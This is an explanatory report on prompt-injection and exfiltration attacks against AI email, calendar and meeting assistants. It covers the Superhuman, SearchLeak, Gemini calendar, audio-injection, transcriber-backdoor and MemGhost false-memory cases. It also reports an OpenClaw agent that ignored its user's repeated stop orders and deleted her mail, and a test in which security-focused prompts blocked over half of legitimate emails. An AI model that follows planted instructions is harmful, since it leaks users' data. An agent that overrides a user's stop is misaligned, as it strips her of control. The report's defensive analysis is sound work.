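Most of these remedies limit what the assistant can do for the user. An assistant that shows no outside links is less useful for research, and one that can write only to known colleagues can't answer a new customer. Vendors therefore tend to allow a list of trusted sites instead of blocking all outside sites, and attackers look for a site on the list that will pass data on to them. Willison describes a Google coding tool whose default list included a site where anyone can set up a page that logs incoming requests.

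### Superhuman: a trusted site that stored the data

Superhuman is an email app with a built-in assistant. In December 2025, researchers at PromptArmor found that a single email could make the assistant leak other messages from the same inbox. They published the details in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* on 12 January 2026.

In the demonstration, the user asked the assistant to summarise the past hour's mail, which included an email with planted instructions. The attack worked even if the user never opened that email. The request brought both the instructions and the private emails into the assistant's context, so the attacker did not have to guess what the user would ask. Priya might well make the same request every morning.

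Superhuman also had a content security policy, but it permitted images from Google Docs, which uses the same web domain as Google Forms. A form's owner can create a link that contains the answers, and opening the link submits them. The researchers made the assistant use one of these links as an image address, with the text of private emails as the answer. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the emails to the attacker's form.

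EchoLeak needed a Microsoft service that would forward a request to the attacker's server. In Superhuman's case, the trusted site stored the data, and the attacker only had to log in to Google and read it. Willison (2026) identifies the root cause as a policy that allowed images from a domain where a simple request could save data. A vendor checking its list of allowed sites for ones that forward requests would have missed this domain.

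The researchers also used the attack to extract the full text of several sensitive emails in a single response and parts of more than 40 emails in another.

Removing Google Docs from the list would not have been enough to protect Superhuman's users, because the assistant could also open any web address to answer questions. The researchers made it visit an attacker's site using an address that contained private data, which worked without an image or Google.

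PromptArmor reported the problem on a Friday night, and by Monday Superhuman had switched off the vulnerable features. It released a first permanent fix on Tuesday. Fixes for its other products followed on 18 December, and the company dealt with further findings in January. Superhuman responded far more quickly than Microsoft did to EchoLeak, although it had the advantage of facing a type of attack that was already well known.

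In April 2026 the researchers reported to OpenAI that Codex, originally a coding agent, could leak mail through Google Forms while sorting a user's inbox. The Superhuman report had publicly described the same method three months earlier, which suggests that vendors do not reliably check their own products for problems found in someone else's. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, according to PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*.

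### SearchLeak: instructions inside a link

A month after EchoLeak was published, Microsoft (2025) described its defences against planted instructions. Some try to influence or monitor the model. Others are ordinary code that blocks known ways of getting data out, whatever the model has written. These blocks cover image injection and malicious links, according to Cyber Security News.

Less than a year later, the data-security company Varonis found another way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through an image. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search page, which employees use to find things in their company's mail, calendars and files.

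The attacker could put his instructions in a link instead of in the text of an email. The search page accepts a query as part of its web address, so a link can open the page with a search already running. Copilot treated the query as instructions to follow as well as text to search for. The attacker sent the victim such a link by email or chat, and Copilot followed his instructions as soon as she clicked it.

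The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that block suspicious addresses would not have flagged it. The attacker's instructions also arrived in the place reserved for the user's own request, so training a model to distrust text in emails and documents doesn't help much against this attack.

EchoLeak could take only what was already in the context, but in SearchLeak the attacker could tell Copilot what to search for, such as Priya's price limit. Varonis lists meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans among the things at risk. The attack it describes in detail takes the subject line of one email, which can be serious because some services put sign-in codes there.

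Microsoft had code to neutralise images in Copilot's answers, but it ran only once an answer was complete. Copilot displays each answer as the model writes it, so the browser had already requested the image by then. PromptArmor found a similar problem in a document assistant that asks users to accept or reject each proposed edit. In PromptArmor's test, the data leaked through an image whether the user accepted or rejected the edit.

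The remaining obstacle was the content security policy, which permitted images from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches a picture from any address it receives, so Bing's server contacted the attacker's site, just as the Teams server had in EchoLeak. Microsoft had closed the Teams route but had not removed every other service on the permitted list that could fetch content from an outside address.

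Varonis advises security teams at companies that use Copilot to treat its output as unsafe until it has been cleaned, which must happen before the browser displays it. It also advises them to treat any permitted site that fetches other addresses as a possible route for leaking data. Both recommendations follow from the attack, but customers can do little about either because Microsoft controls Copilot's display code and its list of permitted sites. Varonis's advice to users to inspect links before clicking is less practical, since the link does go to Microsoft.

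Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists SearchLeak as fully fixed and not exploited. It rates the severity as "Critical" but scores it only 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scores it 7.5. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), the scores differ because Microsoft counted the victim's click as a mitigating factor, while the database's score assumed that no user action was necessary. Microsoft is right, because the attack does not start until someone opens the link.

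### Measuring leaks that the user cannot see

These cases show that a leak is possible, but not how often an attempt succeeds or how often the user would notice. Lan, Kaul and colleagues measured both in a controlled test at eBay, reported in *Silent Egress* (2026). In networking, "egress" means traffic leaving a system.

The researchers built an agent that automatically fetches any web page mentioned in the conversation and puts its title, description and text into the model's context. The user always asked for a summary of a page. The context also contained made-up private data, such as an API key, which is a password that one program uses to access another. Instructions on the page told the model to send this data to a server they controlled. They recorded the traffic at the server, so they could check whether an attack had worked without relying on the agent's answer.

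The team tested four locations for the instructions on the page. The agent reached the page either directly or through a redirect, and the instructions told it to send the data either whole or in four pieces. The team ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88%. It never did so in 120 further runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer the user saw looked normal, so a company that checked only the answers would have missed nearly all of these attacks.

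The 88% counts any contact with the server, even if the request carried no recognisable private data. When the instructions were to send the data whole, the first request contained private data in 232 of 240 runs. When they were to send it in pieces, that fell to 63 of 240. Overall, the first request carried private data in about 61% of runs. Later requests may have carried more, but the paper's figures for them don't make sense. For data sent in pieces, it gives a lower leak rate for the first three requests combined than for the first request alone, which is impossible under its own definition.

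Splitting the data helps an attacker because a filter that looks for a complete password won't find one in a four-letter fragment. But it also gives the model more steps to get wrong. The agent contacted the server in 77% of runs with split data, compared with 99% of the other runs.

The setup also favoured the attacker. The private data was already in the context, so the model did not have to find it. The system prompt contained no security advice in the main test, and the only model tested was Qwen2.5 7B, which is small and fairly old. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, but call their success rates a lower bound because their planted instructions were simple. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they did not test any. The results are good evidence that a leak can leave no trace in the answer, but little evidence of how often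 Priya's assistant would leak.

A smaller experiment compared defences, with 30 runs for each. With no defence, all 30 attacks succeeded. Warning the model never to follow instructions from web pages reduced this to 20. Putting markers around the outside text made no difference by itself, but 17 attacks succeeded when the markers were combined with the warning, fewer than with the warning alone. A list of permitted sites, enforced by code outside the model, stopped every attack.

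Other filters also stopped every attack, but those results are less convincing. One filter blocked addresses containing suspicious words, including a word in the researchers' own attack address. A real attacker could choose a different address. Another filter looked for random-looking text such as passwords, and when it was active, the model did not try to send the data. That is hard to explain, since nothing in the filter's description suggests that the model could detect the filter.

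The test of the list of permitted sites was also easy, because the list contained only four sites and the attacker's server was not one of them. In EchoLeak, Superhuman and SearchLeak, the data left through a site that the vendor had deliberately permitted. The researchers recognise this weakness and warn that attackers can use trusted sites that have been compromised or that redirect requests. Such a list is still a much firmer barrier than a warning to the model, but the vendor has to know what every site on it will do with a request, and a company the size of Microsoft or Google runs many services under the same few domains.

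## What can an attacker do through a calendar invitation or a meeting?

A stranger can put text in front of Priya's assistant through a calendar invitation as well as an email. The sender chooses the invitation's title and description, and Priya's calendar may show the event before she has replied. If she then asks the assistant what she has on this week, the stranger's words enter its context alongside her real appointments. People who join her calls can also add text, because the assistant transcribes what they say.

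Researchers have shown that invitations work as a way in, using a product that many people have. For speech there is far less evidence.

### An invitation that waits for a question

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. In most of their demonstrations, they put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. The instructions took effect only when the user asked an ordinary question, such as which meetings were coming up.

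Gemini's main model plans the task and hands parts of it to helper agents, such as one for the calendar and one for smart-home devices. As precautions, Google had prevented helpers from starting other helpers and let the main model see only the helpers' output. But the calendar helper's output is a list of events with their titles, so the planted title reached the main model anyway. In many of the attacks, the title contained an instruction for the model to carry out only after the user said something like "thanks". When the user did, the main model, which can start any helper, carried it out.

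The researchers list 14 possible outcomes and rate the risk of each.

| Outcome | Risk rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows of the user's home | Critical | Demonstrated |
| Streaming video of the user through Zoom | Critical | Demonstrated |
| Leaking emails | Critical | Demonstrated with the subject line of one email |
| A worm that emails itself to the user's contacts | Critical | Argued from the email leak |
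| Leaking meetings | Very high | Demonstrated with six meeting titles |
| Phishing for passwords or card numbers | Very high | Argued from the advertising attack |
| Reading out abuse | High | Demonstrated |
| Switching on the boiler | High | Demonstrated |
| Turning on the lights | High | Demonstrated |
| Finding the user's approximate location | High | Demonstrated |
| Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium | Demonstrated |
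| Downloading a file to the user's phone | Medium | Demonstrated |
| Advertising an investment | Medium | Demonstrated |
| Lasting disinformation through the assistant's memory | Low | Taken from another researcher's earlier work |

The attacks that opened Zoom or a web browser worked only on Android. For Priya's company, the leak of meeting titles may matter most, because a title such as "Supplier price limit" can reveal a lot by itself. As in the email attacks, Gemini sent the data out as part of a web address, which it opened in the phone's browser.

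To rate the attacks, Nassi and colleagues adapted a cybersecurity standard from the car industry that combines an impact score with a likelihood score. The impact score comes from the worst of an attack's financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. The likelihood score averages six factors: the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target and preparation time, and how much the user has to do. None of these factors measures how often Gemini obeyed the planted text, and the paper gives no success rates, so "very likely" means that an attack is easy to try. All but one of the 14 outcomes received that rating, so the ranking mostly reflects how bad each outcome would be.

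The researchers conclude that 73% of the threats carry a high to critical risk, but they list ten of 14 at that level, or 71%. They may have counted the video attack twice, since they carried it out through both an invitation and an email.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of attacks like these, points out that text planted in a calendar can take effect when the user asks about events, but isn't guaranteed to. In several demonstrations, the victim also had a chance to notice something wrong, because Gemini included the planted title in its answer before the user thanked it.

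The invitation must first reach the calendar. Google lets users choose whether to show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond to the invitation by email. The strictest setting would stop an unknown rival from adding an event that Priya never accepted. Nassi and colleagues argue that most people probably keep the default. They also cite Google's warning that the known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, and add that a spouse, boss or former friend may already count as a known sender. The same would be true of Priya's supplier, or of anyone who had taken over his account.

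### What Google changed

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025 and published them that August. In the meantime, Google required users to approve more of the sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links, and added a classifier to filter out planted instructions. It said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations. According to The Decoder's *Attackers can hijack Google Gemini with a simple prompt*, these defences are active in all Gemini applications. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on its live products.

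Nassi and colleagues estimate that a set of five defences, which overlaps only partly with Google's, would reduce every risk to medium or lower. One defence is to run each request twice, with and without the outside data, and ask for the user's approval if the results differ. The researchers rescored the attacks without testing them again. They based the lower scores on the assumption that an attacker facing these defences would need a cluster of GPUs (the chips that run large AI models), expert knowledge and several months of preparation.

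### A private summary in a new event

In January 2026 the application-security company Miggo described another attack on Gemini through a calendar invitation. The attacker wrote the instructions in ordinary language in the event's description, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the attack required a cluster of GPUs. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) explains that Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of a user's events so that it can answer questions about the schedule.

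Suppose Priya asks whether she has any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini reads the planted description along with the rest of her calendar. It follows the instructions by summarising all her meetings for a particular day and putting the summary in the description of a new event. It then gives Priya a harmless answer. According to The Hacker News, the attacker could see the new event in "many" companies' calendar set-ups, while SiliconANGLE (2026) says "some". Neither gives a number. Whether the attacker can see the event depends largely on the company's sharing settings. If Priya's company lets all staff open each other's calendars, a colleague could read the summary, but a rival outside the company would need some other way to see the event.

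The data left through a normal calendar function, so removing links and images from Gemini's answer would not have helped. Discussing a different flaw, also reported by The Hacker News, the security company Praetorian made the general point that any field, log or file a model can write to can become a way out for data.

Google had said in 2025 that users would have to approve potentially risky operations involving their mail, calendars and files. But by Miggo's account, the user only had to ask about her schedule for the private summary to reach the attacker. If Miggo tested the attack after that change, as seems likely, then either Gemini did not treat creating an event as risky or the approval step failed. Treating it as routine would be defensible, since people often ask assistants to create events and would soon tire of approving each one. SiliconANGLE also reports that the attack got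 past defences meant to detect malicious prompts, as the EchoLeak email had.

Google has since fixed the flaw. Miggo showed that the attack could work, but the press accounts give no success rate and mention no victims.

### A weekly report from Zoom's agent

An attacker can also target the meeting platform's own assistant. Zoom's agent, ZoomMate, works with data from across a user's Zoom account and connected services such as OneDrive. It can run code on Zoom's servers, and that code can connect to the internet. PromptArmor's *Attacker Takes Over Zoom AI* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which the user asks for a report on the week's meetings and receives one that looks normal, while hidden code connects the agent to an attacker's server. The attacker can then send commands to collect meeting transcripts, messages and data from the connected services. The connection stays open even if the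 user clicks "stop" and closes Zoom.

The hidden code came from a Skill, an add-on that the user had uploaded to Zoom. Zoom warns people who upload a Skill that it has not verified the add-on and that they should trust its creator before installing it. The demonstration is therefore more like a person installing malicious software than like EchoLeak. PromptArmor writes that the same attack would also work through text planted in something the agent reads, such as an email. That is plausible, but its demonstration used the Skill. An attack by email would also have to get the model to run the attacker's code, and that step could fail.

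PromptArmor considers the agent's internet access an intended feature and found no specific fault to report to Zoom. It published the demonstration to tell users about a risk they may not know they are taking. Its account does not include a reply from Zoom.

Agents have legitimate uses for code that can reach the internet, such as fetching data for a report, so PromptArmor may well be right that everything worked as Zoom intended. If so, customers can't count on a fix, because Zoom has no reason to fix a feature that works as planned. PromptArmor also found no setting that lets users or administrators restrict the agent's internet connections. If there is none, a company that objects to these connections can only limit what it connects to the agent, control which Skills its staff install, or do without the agent.

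### Talking to the notetaker

In the Zoom demonstration, the attacker stole meetings. An attacker could also use a meeting to give instructions to the assistant. If a guest on Priya's call says an instruction aloud, the words will appear in the transcript, and the model that writes the summary will read them.

No one appears to have published a controlled test of whether this works on a commercial notetaker. By comparison, researchers have repeatedly extracted private data from widely used email assistants and described each step. For meetings, the evidence is mainly an essay that draws on research into summaries and laboratory studies of speech models. A guest also faces a difficulty that an email sender does not, because the other people on the call can hear him, at least until they leave.

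An attacker may be able to shape an AI meeting summary without giving the assistant an instruction. Evron and Schneier (2025) argue in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* that participants can do this through the way they speak. They can use phrases such as "key takeaway" and "action item", which match the headings in many summaries. They can keep their statements short, repeat them, and contrast the point they want recorded with the one they want left out. They can also speak early in the meeting or when the subject changes.

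Suppose the supplier says three times that the key outcome is a delivery date in March, and Priya says only once, halfway through a long discussion, that her company hasn't agreed to it. If the summary records March as settled, the supplier benefits without having lied to the software or broken any rule. A filter for planted instructions wouldn't catch this, because there are none to find.

The evidence for this tactic comes from earlier research on automatic summaries. Evron and Schneier cite findings that models rely too heavily on the beginning of news articles, and often give too much weight to the start or end of a transcript and too little to the middle. Those findings make the tactic plausible, but news is a poor guide to meetings. Journalists put the most important facts first, so favouring the opening is reasonable for a model trained on news. Evron and Schneier report no experiment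 that tested these techniques on a notetaker and compared the summaries.

They predict that the practice will spread as people learn the tricks, much as website owners learned to rank higher in search engines, and that colleagues will disapprove of anyone who does it too obviously. They give no figures on how many people do it now. Counting them would be hard, since a person who says "the action item is" may only be trying to help the notetaker record it correctly.

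That overlap also causes problems for the proposed defences. The essay suggests that summarisers could give less weight to repeated statements and to phrases that sound important. But people often repeat a point because it matters, and this defence would reduce an honest chairperson's influence over the record, as well as the manipulator's, if the chairperson sums up clearly at the end. A simpler precaution is for someone who was at the meeting to check the decisions and tasks before the notes go out. The notes need this check anyway, because notetakers assign tasks to the wrong person so often that a task planted by an attacker would not look unusual.

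### Instructions hidden in sound

An attacker could hide the instruction in the audio so that nobody overhears it. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that process sound directly instead of reading a transcript. In the paper's scenario, the attacker can change a recording but can't see or change what the user asks about it. The attacker also has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, which anyone can download for an open model.

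A program with access to the model's weights can calculate how each small change to the recording affects the model's response. It makes thousands of rounds of small changes to bring the response closer to a text the attacker has chosen, while trying to keep the recording close to how the original would sound in a room with a slight echo. It also adjusts the sound so that the recording has enough influence on the response compared with the user's request. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so the researchers prepared each recording using 100 requests and tested it on 100 new ones.

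The researchers attacked 13 open models, and the average success rates for different kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79% to 96%. Some attacks made the model refuse a request or claim that the recording was empty. The attack closest to Priya's worries made the model look up the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. It worked in 95%, 83% and 59% of attempts on the three tool-using models tested. The model with the 59% rate often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email.

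Chen and colleagues then tried their recordings on three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. The success rate ranged from 14% to 98%, depending on the agent and the type of attack. The rates for unauthorised tool use were 41%, 58% and 65%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the attack works, because the researchers used only recordings that had already worked on an open model closely related to the agents.

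The attack would be considerably harder in a real meeting. When the researchers placed a 15-second altered passage in a longer recording, success fell from 97% for a one-minute clip to 58% for a ten-minute one. That test used the smallest model and a simple goal, making the model claim that it heard nothing. Doubling the altered passage to 30 seconds raised success in the ten-minute clip to 89%, but the researchers did not test longer recordings, and many meetings last an hour. They also fed the recordings directly to the models, whereas the sound in a live call would pass through the meeting software's compression and noise removal, with other people talking over it. The researchers name Zoom's assistant and ChatGPT's recording mode as possible targets but tested neither.

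The evidence is also too weak to call the changes "imperceptible", because the researchers measured them with computed sound-quality scores and did not ask anyone to listen. The attack faces another obstacle in assistants like Priya's, where the model that writes the summary sees only the transcript. The attacker would have to make the speech recogniser write the instruction into the transcript, which is a different task from the one tested.

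Defending a model that processes audio directly is not easy either. Warning the model about hidden instructions made little difference to most of the attacks. Having a model check its own answers for signs of an attack caught 28% of attacks. A detector that measured how much weight the model internally gave to the recording caught 93%, but this fell to 69% once the attacker adjusted the recordings to avoid it.

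### A transcriber that adds a payment request

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who tampers with a speech-recognition model before the meeting, during fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. He never touches the meeting or its audio. He could be a dishonest employee or someone who has broken into a supplier's systems. The tampered model transcribes everyone normally until one particular person speaks, then adds text to that person's words. Security researchers call a hidden rule of this kind a backdoor.

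The researchers first trained the model to tell speakers apart. They then trained it on the target's speech with altered transcripts and other people's speech with correct transcripts, so that it would change its behaviour only for the target. Two minutes of real recordings were enough when they added 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program. Many executives have at least two minutes of their speech online.

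In the test most relevant to meetings, the added text asked for a $5,000 bank transfer. The researchers used recordings of the actor Judi Dench and two open models, Whisper and Qwen2.5-Omni. Whisper inserted the request into 93.2% of her clips and Qwen into 77.4%. With other speakers, this happened in 1.7% and 3.3% of clips. The team then passed the transcripts to agents running on GPT-4o and three Claude models in a simulated bank. Where the transcript contained the request, the agents made the transfer in 47.9% to 94.8% of cases, depending on the combination of speech model and agent. Multiplying the two stages gives a transfer for roughly 38% to 77% of her clips. (The paper's abstract has somewhat different figures, 96.9% for inserting the request and at most 87.5% for carrying it out.)

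The researchers gave the agents each transcript as the user's own request, so an agent that acted on one was not treating data as instructions. This is a fair test of a voice assistant that carries out spoken orders. But a notetaker's model receives a transcript as material to summarise, and the study doesn't measure how often an agent would act on a payment request in that material.

Another version of the attack reversed the target's meaning by adding or removing a "not". In a negotiation, this could be worse than an invented payment, because one missing word is easy to overlook. The attack worked in 35% of the clips where such a change was possible. It also made the model much worse at transcribing ordinary speech, raising the share of wrong words on one standard test from 6.7% to 19.7%. A company comparing transcribers would probably notice that increase.

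The setting was again unlike a meeting, as the recordings were clips of celebrities. In a simpler test, where the model replaced the target's words with a fixed phrase, the attack on Whisper succeeded on 90.2% of Dench's clips but on only 50% to 68% of the clips from each of four other actors. Limiting the sound to what a telephone line carries reduced the figure for Dench to 53%. Further training on clean speech almost completely removed the backdoor from Whisper, even when the clean speech did not include the target. This training was less effective on Qwen, and in one such test the attack's average success rate fell only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

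A vendor that uses someone else's speech model unchanged has no such protection. Testing the model on the vendor's own staff would not help, because it would transcribe all their voices accurately. If the target were Priya's finance director, the first sign of trouble might be an action item on the task board for someone to make a payment. A colleague who had been at the meeting could spot the error, but an agent working through the board would have only the text.

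## What can go wrong besides leaked data?

An invented payment request could cost Priya's company money without revealing any of its data. An email assistant can similarly do damage by misreporting an email, letting a fraudulent one through, or saving a false fact and relying on it for weeks. Even without an attacker, it can delete mail that its user wanted to keep.

### Summaries that don't match the email

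Most business email uses HTML, the formatting language of web pages, which lets a sender hide text by colouring it white or shrinking it to nothing. Priya would see an ordinary message, but an assistant that reads the underlying code would also read the hidden text.

In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney measured the effect for the security company Forcepoint. He built an add-in for Outlook, Microsoft's email program, that sent each message to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 for a summary. He tested two versions of one email that looked almost identical to a reader. The altered version contained a hidden note that gave different details, presented them as the authoritative ones, and told the model not to mention the note. Nearly half of the text that reached the model was invisible to the recipient.

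Gibney ran each version ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false invoice amount, €46,200, which was more than five times the real one. They also gave a false date and left out the deadline and the person named in the visible text. None contained any hint of a contradiction. The summaries of the clean version contained none of the false details.

The ten-out-of-ten result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Gibney used a single email and turned off the random variation in the model's output, so the runs were close to one trial repeated ten times. His summariser also had no protections, which he calls the most vulnerable way to build such a system, so a commercial product might well do better.

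Hidden text in an email can also add false content to its summary. IT Brew (2025) describes a demonstration by 0din, a programme that pays researchers to find flaws in AI products, in which Gemini's summary of an email included a false warning and the phone number of a fake support line. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Permiso later got similar alerts into Microsoft Copilot's summaries. One of them, Andi Ahmeti, was struck by "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's own interface. This is only an impression, but it makes sense, because a user who is careful with a stranger's email may trust a warning in the summary panel that seems to come from Microsoft.

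An attacker could use the same method to make the assistant describe a fraudulent email as urgent, or its sender as verified. Gibney did not test this, but a model that follows instructions in a hidden note to replace an invoice amount could plausibly do this too.

His main advice is to give the model only the text the user can see. This would have stopped his own attack, but it would not stop a visible instruction at the bottom of a long email. Priya may never read that far, because she asked for a summary to avoid reading all of it.

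### Deciding which mail is fraudulent

An attacker doesn't need to give the assistant instructions if it accepts his email as genuine. Phishing emails imitate trustworthy senders to get passwords or money, and an assistant that sorts mail has to judge whether an email is genuine, much as a person would.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested how far that judgement depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product's maker gives the model. The test used 1,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 phishing emails, which a Gemini model wrote around real malicious links from databases of reported phishing. Eleven models decided whether to go ahead with the links in each email or block them. Each model judged every email under ten different system prompts, for a total of 220,000 decisions.

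Six of the prompts gave the assistant a general attitude to its work. These are the averages across the 11 models:

| Attitude in the system prompt | Phishing let through | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Trust the context | 37% | 32% |
| Helpful | 40% | 36% |
| None, only the basic task | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

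The safest prompt blocked more than half of the legitimate mail, which would make an assistant close to useless. Results varied the most across prompts for GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive OpenAI model. It missed under 1% of phishing with the security-first prompt and 97% with the efficiency-first prompt, which told it to act as an executive assistant whose main concern was avoiding delays.

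In Litvak's averages, the efficiency-first prompt led to more missed attacks and more false alarms than giving the model no attitude, and "helpful" did worse on both than "balanced". These results don't fully support the strict trade-off he describes between missed attacks and false alarms. A company that tells its assistant to avoid delays may therefore miss more attacks and also block more legitimate mail.

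He then tried a more specific prompt that told the model to check whether the links in an email led to the sender's own web domain. GPT-4o-mini now caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate mail. This result overstates how well the rule works, because 98.4% of the legitimate emails in the test linked to the sender's own domain. In practice, people often send links to file-sharing or video-call services, as Priya's supplier might when he shares his drawings. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails of this kind, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of them.

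The domain-matching rule is also easy to get around. For about $10 a year, an attacker can register a domain and use it for both the email address and the link. The test included 73 phishing emails like this, and GPT-4o-mini caught 30.1% of them. The models had followed their instructions, checked that the domains matched and treated the match as a good sign. Litvak reports that 98% of the longer explanations cited the match. His breakdown lists explicit mentions of domain consistency at 65%, so the higher figure probably includes vaguer phrases such as "no red flags".

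A revised prompt allowed the models to block an email that looked suspicious even if the domains matched. With it, GPT-4o-mini caught 76.7% of the 73 phishing emails and blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 95.9% but blocked 67.6% of legitimate mail. Because the same prompt can affect models so differently, a vendor that replaces the model behind its assistant but keeps the old prompt could unknowingly change how much phishing gets through.

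Litvak argues that better wording can't close the remaining gap, because the text of an email doesn't reveal who registered a domain or when. GPT-4o-mini called one attacker's domain "established", though it had no way to check. A tool that looks up a domain's age would give the model a fact that the attacker can't make up.

The percentages don't predict how Priya's assistant would perform. Half of the test emails were phishing, language models wrote their text, and Litvak left out the larger reasoning models because he thought they were too slow and expensive for sorting mail. The comparison between prompts is sounder, since the models and emails stayed the same.

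### A false memory from one email

A phishing email that Priya's assistant lets through can cause harm only if someone acts on it. If an email plants a false memory in the assistant, that memory can affect its answers long after the email has left its context.

Some agents keep notes between conversations. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, stores what it has learned about its user in text files that it can edit, and it loads the main files at the start of each session. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) studied whether a single email could make such an agent save something false. In one case from the paper, described by The Hacker News, the false note raised the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle to $10,000. Priya's attacker might instead plant a note that her supplier has changed his bank account.

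The attacker in the study gets only one attempt and can't see how the victim's agent reacts. The researchers therefore used their own simulated agent to train a small language model, MemGhost, to write the emails. Another model scored each attempt. An email scored well if the simulated agent saved the false memory in a file it would load in later sessions and didn't reveal this in its reply to the user. After training, MemGhost could write an email for a new false memory without further practice.

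The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the note, did not mention it, and acted on it in a later session. They tested 56 cases that they had not used in training. In background mode, the agent checks the inbox on a schedule. In foreground mode, the user asks it to check and reads its reply. The last column shows what happened when the user also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done.

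| Agent and model | Background | Foreground | Foreground, with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

(Hermes is another personal agent, and the Claude Code SDK is Anthropic's toolkit for building agents.)

Cruder emails that simply told the agent to silently save a note never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so the training evidently made the difference.

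The 87.5% figure partly reflects how Zhang and colleagues chose their cases. They wrote 200 cases, put each false memory directly into OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour. Every false memory they kept was therefore already known to work on that agent once it was stored. An attacker with a particular lie in mind would probably succeed less often.

The tests also began with the email already in the inbox, so they did not cover spam filters. Yechao Zhang, the paper's first author, told The Hacker News in July 2026 that the team had since sent the emails from an ordinary Gmail account to another connected to OpenClaw. Some went to spam, but in more than half of the cases the agent still saved the false note without telling the user. This result is not in the paper, and it covers only whether the agent saved the note, not the note's effect on later sessions.

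Asking for a report is an easy precaution, but it does more to help the user notice the attack than to prevent it. OpenClaw still saved the false note in 67.9% of the cases where the user asked for a report. Priya would have to read the report, recognise the problem and remove the note. In background mode, nobody is there to ask for a report, and the agent may send no message.

OpenClaw objects that the researchers did not set up its agent as its security guidance recommends. The guidance tells users to have a separate agent, with no access to memory or files, read untrusted mail and pass only a summary to the main agent. This setup would stop an email from directly triggering the main agent's tools, and it is worth testing. An attacker's false claim might still reach the main agent, because Gibney's experiment shows that a summary can carry such a claim. OpenClaw told The Hacker News that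 it is also considering confirmation prompts and logs for memory changes that come from outside content.

A planted email could also copy itself to other people. In 2024, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton demonstrated this with Morris II, named after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Their email made an assistant repeat the planted instructions in the messages it sent, so that the next person's assistant would follow them too. They tested it on email assistants built for the experiment. Such a worm spreads fastest among assistants that send mail without approval, which Claude's Auto mode now allows. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a false memory could also pass from one agent to another.

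### An agent that deleted its user's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it started deleting her mail anyway.

Willison reproduced her posts about the incident, including a screenshot of her messages to the agent. Within three minutes, she asked it what it was doing, told it not to do that, and twice told it to stop. It kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

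How much email Yue lost is unclear. The researcher Kate Crawford told a technology conference that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). But the command in the screenshot would not have deleted recent mail or anything on the list.

Yue says the problem was the size of her inbox. The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, and she later called it a "rookie mistake" to trust it with the real one. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software has a model summarize it and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. According to Yue, the summary left out her instruction to wait.

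This is her own account, and nobody appears to have published logs that would confirm it, but an experiment inspired by the incident makes her account believable. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox, the same kind of request and an instruction not to act until told. Once the session reached 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted user then sent the agent messages such as "continue".

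The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted mail without approval in 30 of them. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where it remained (8%).

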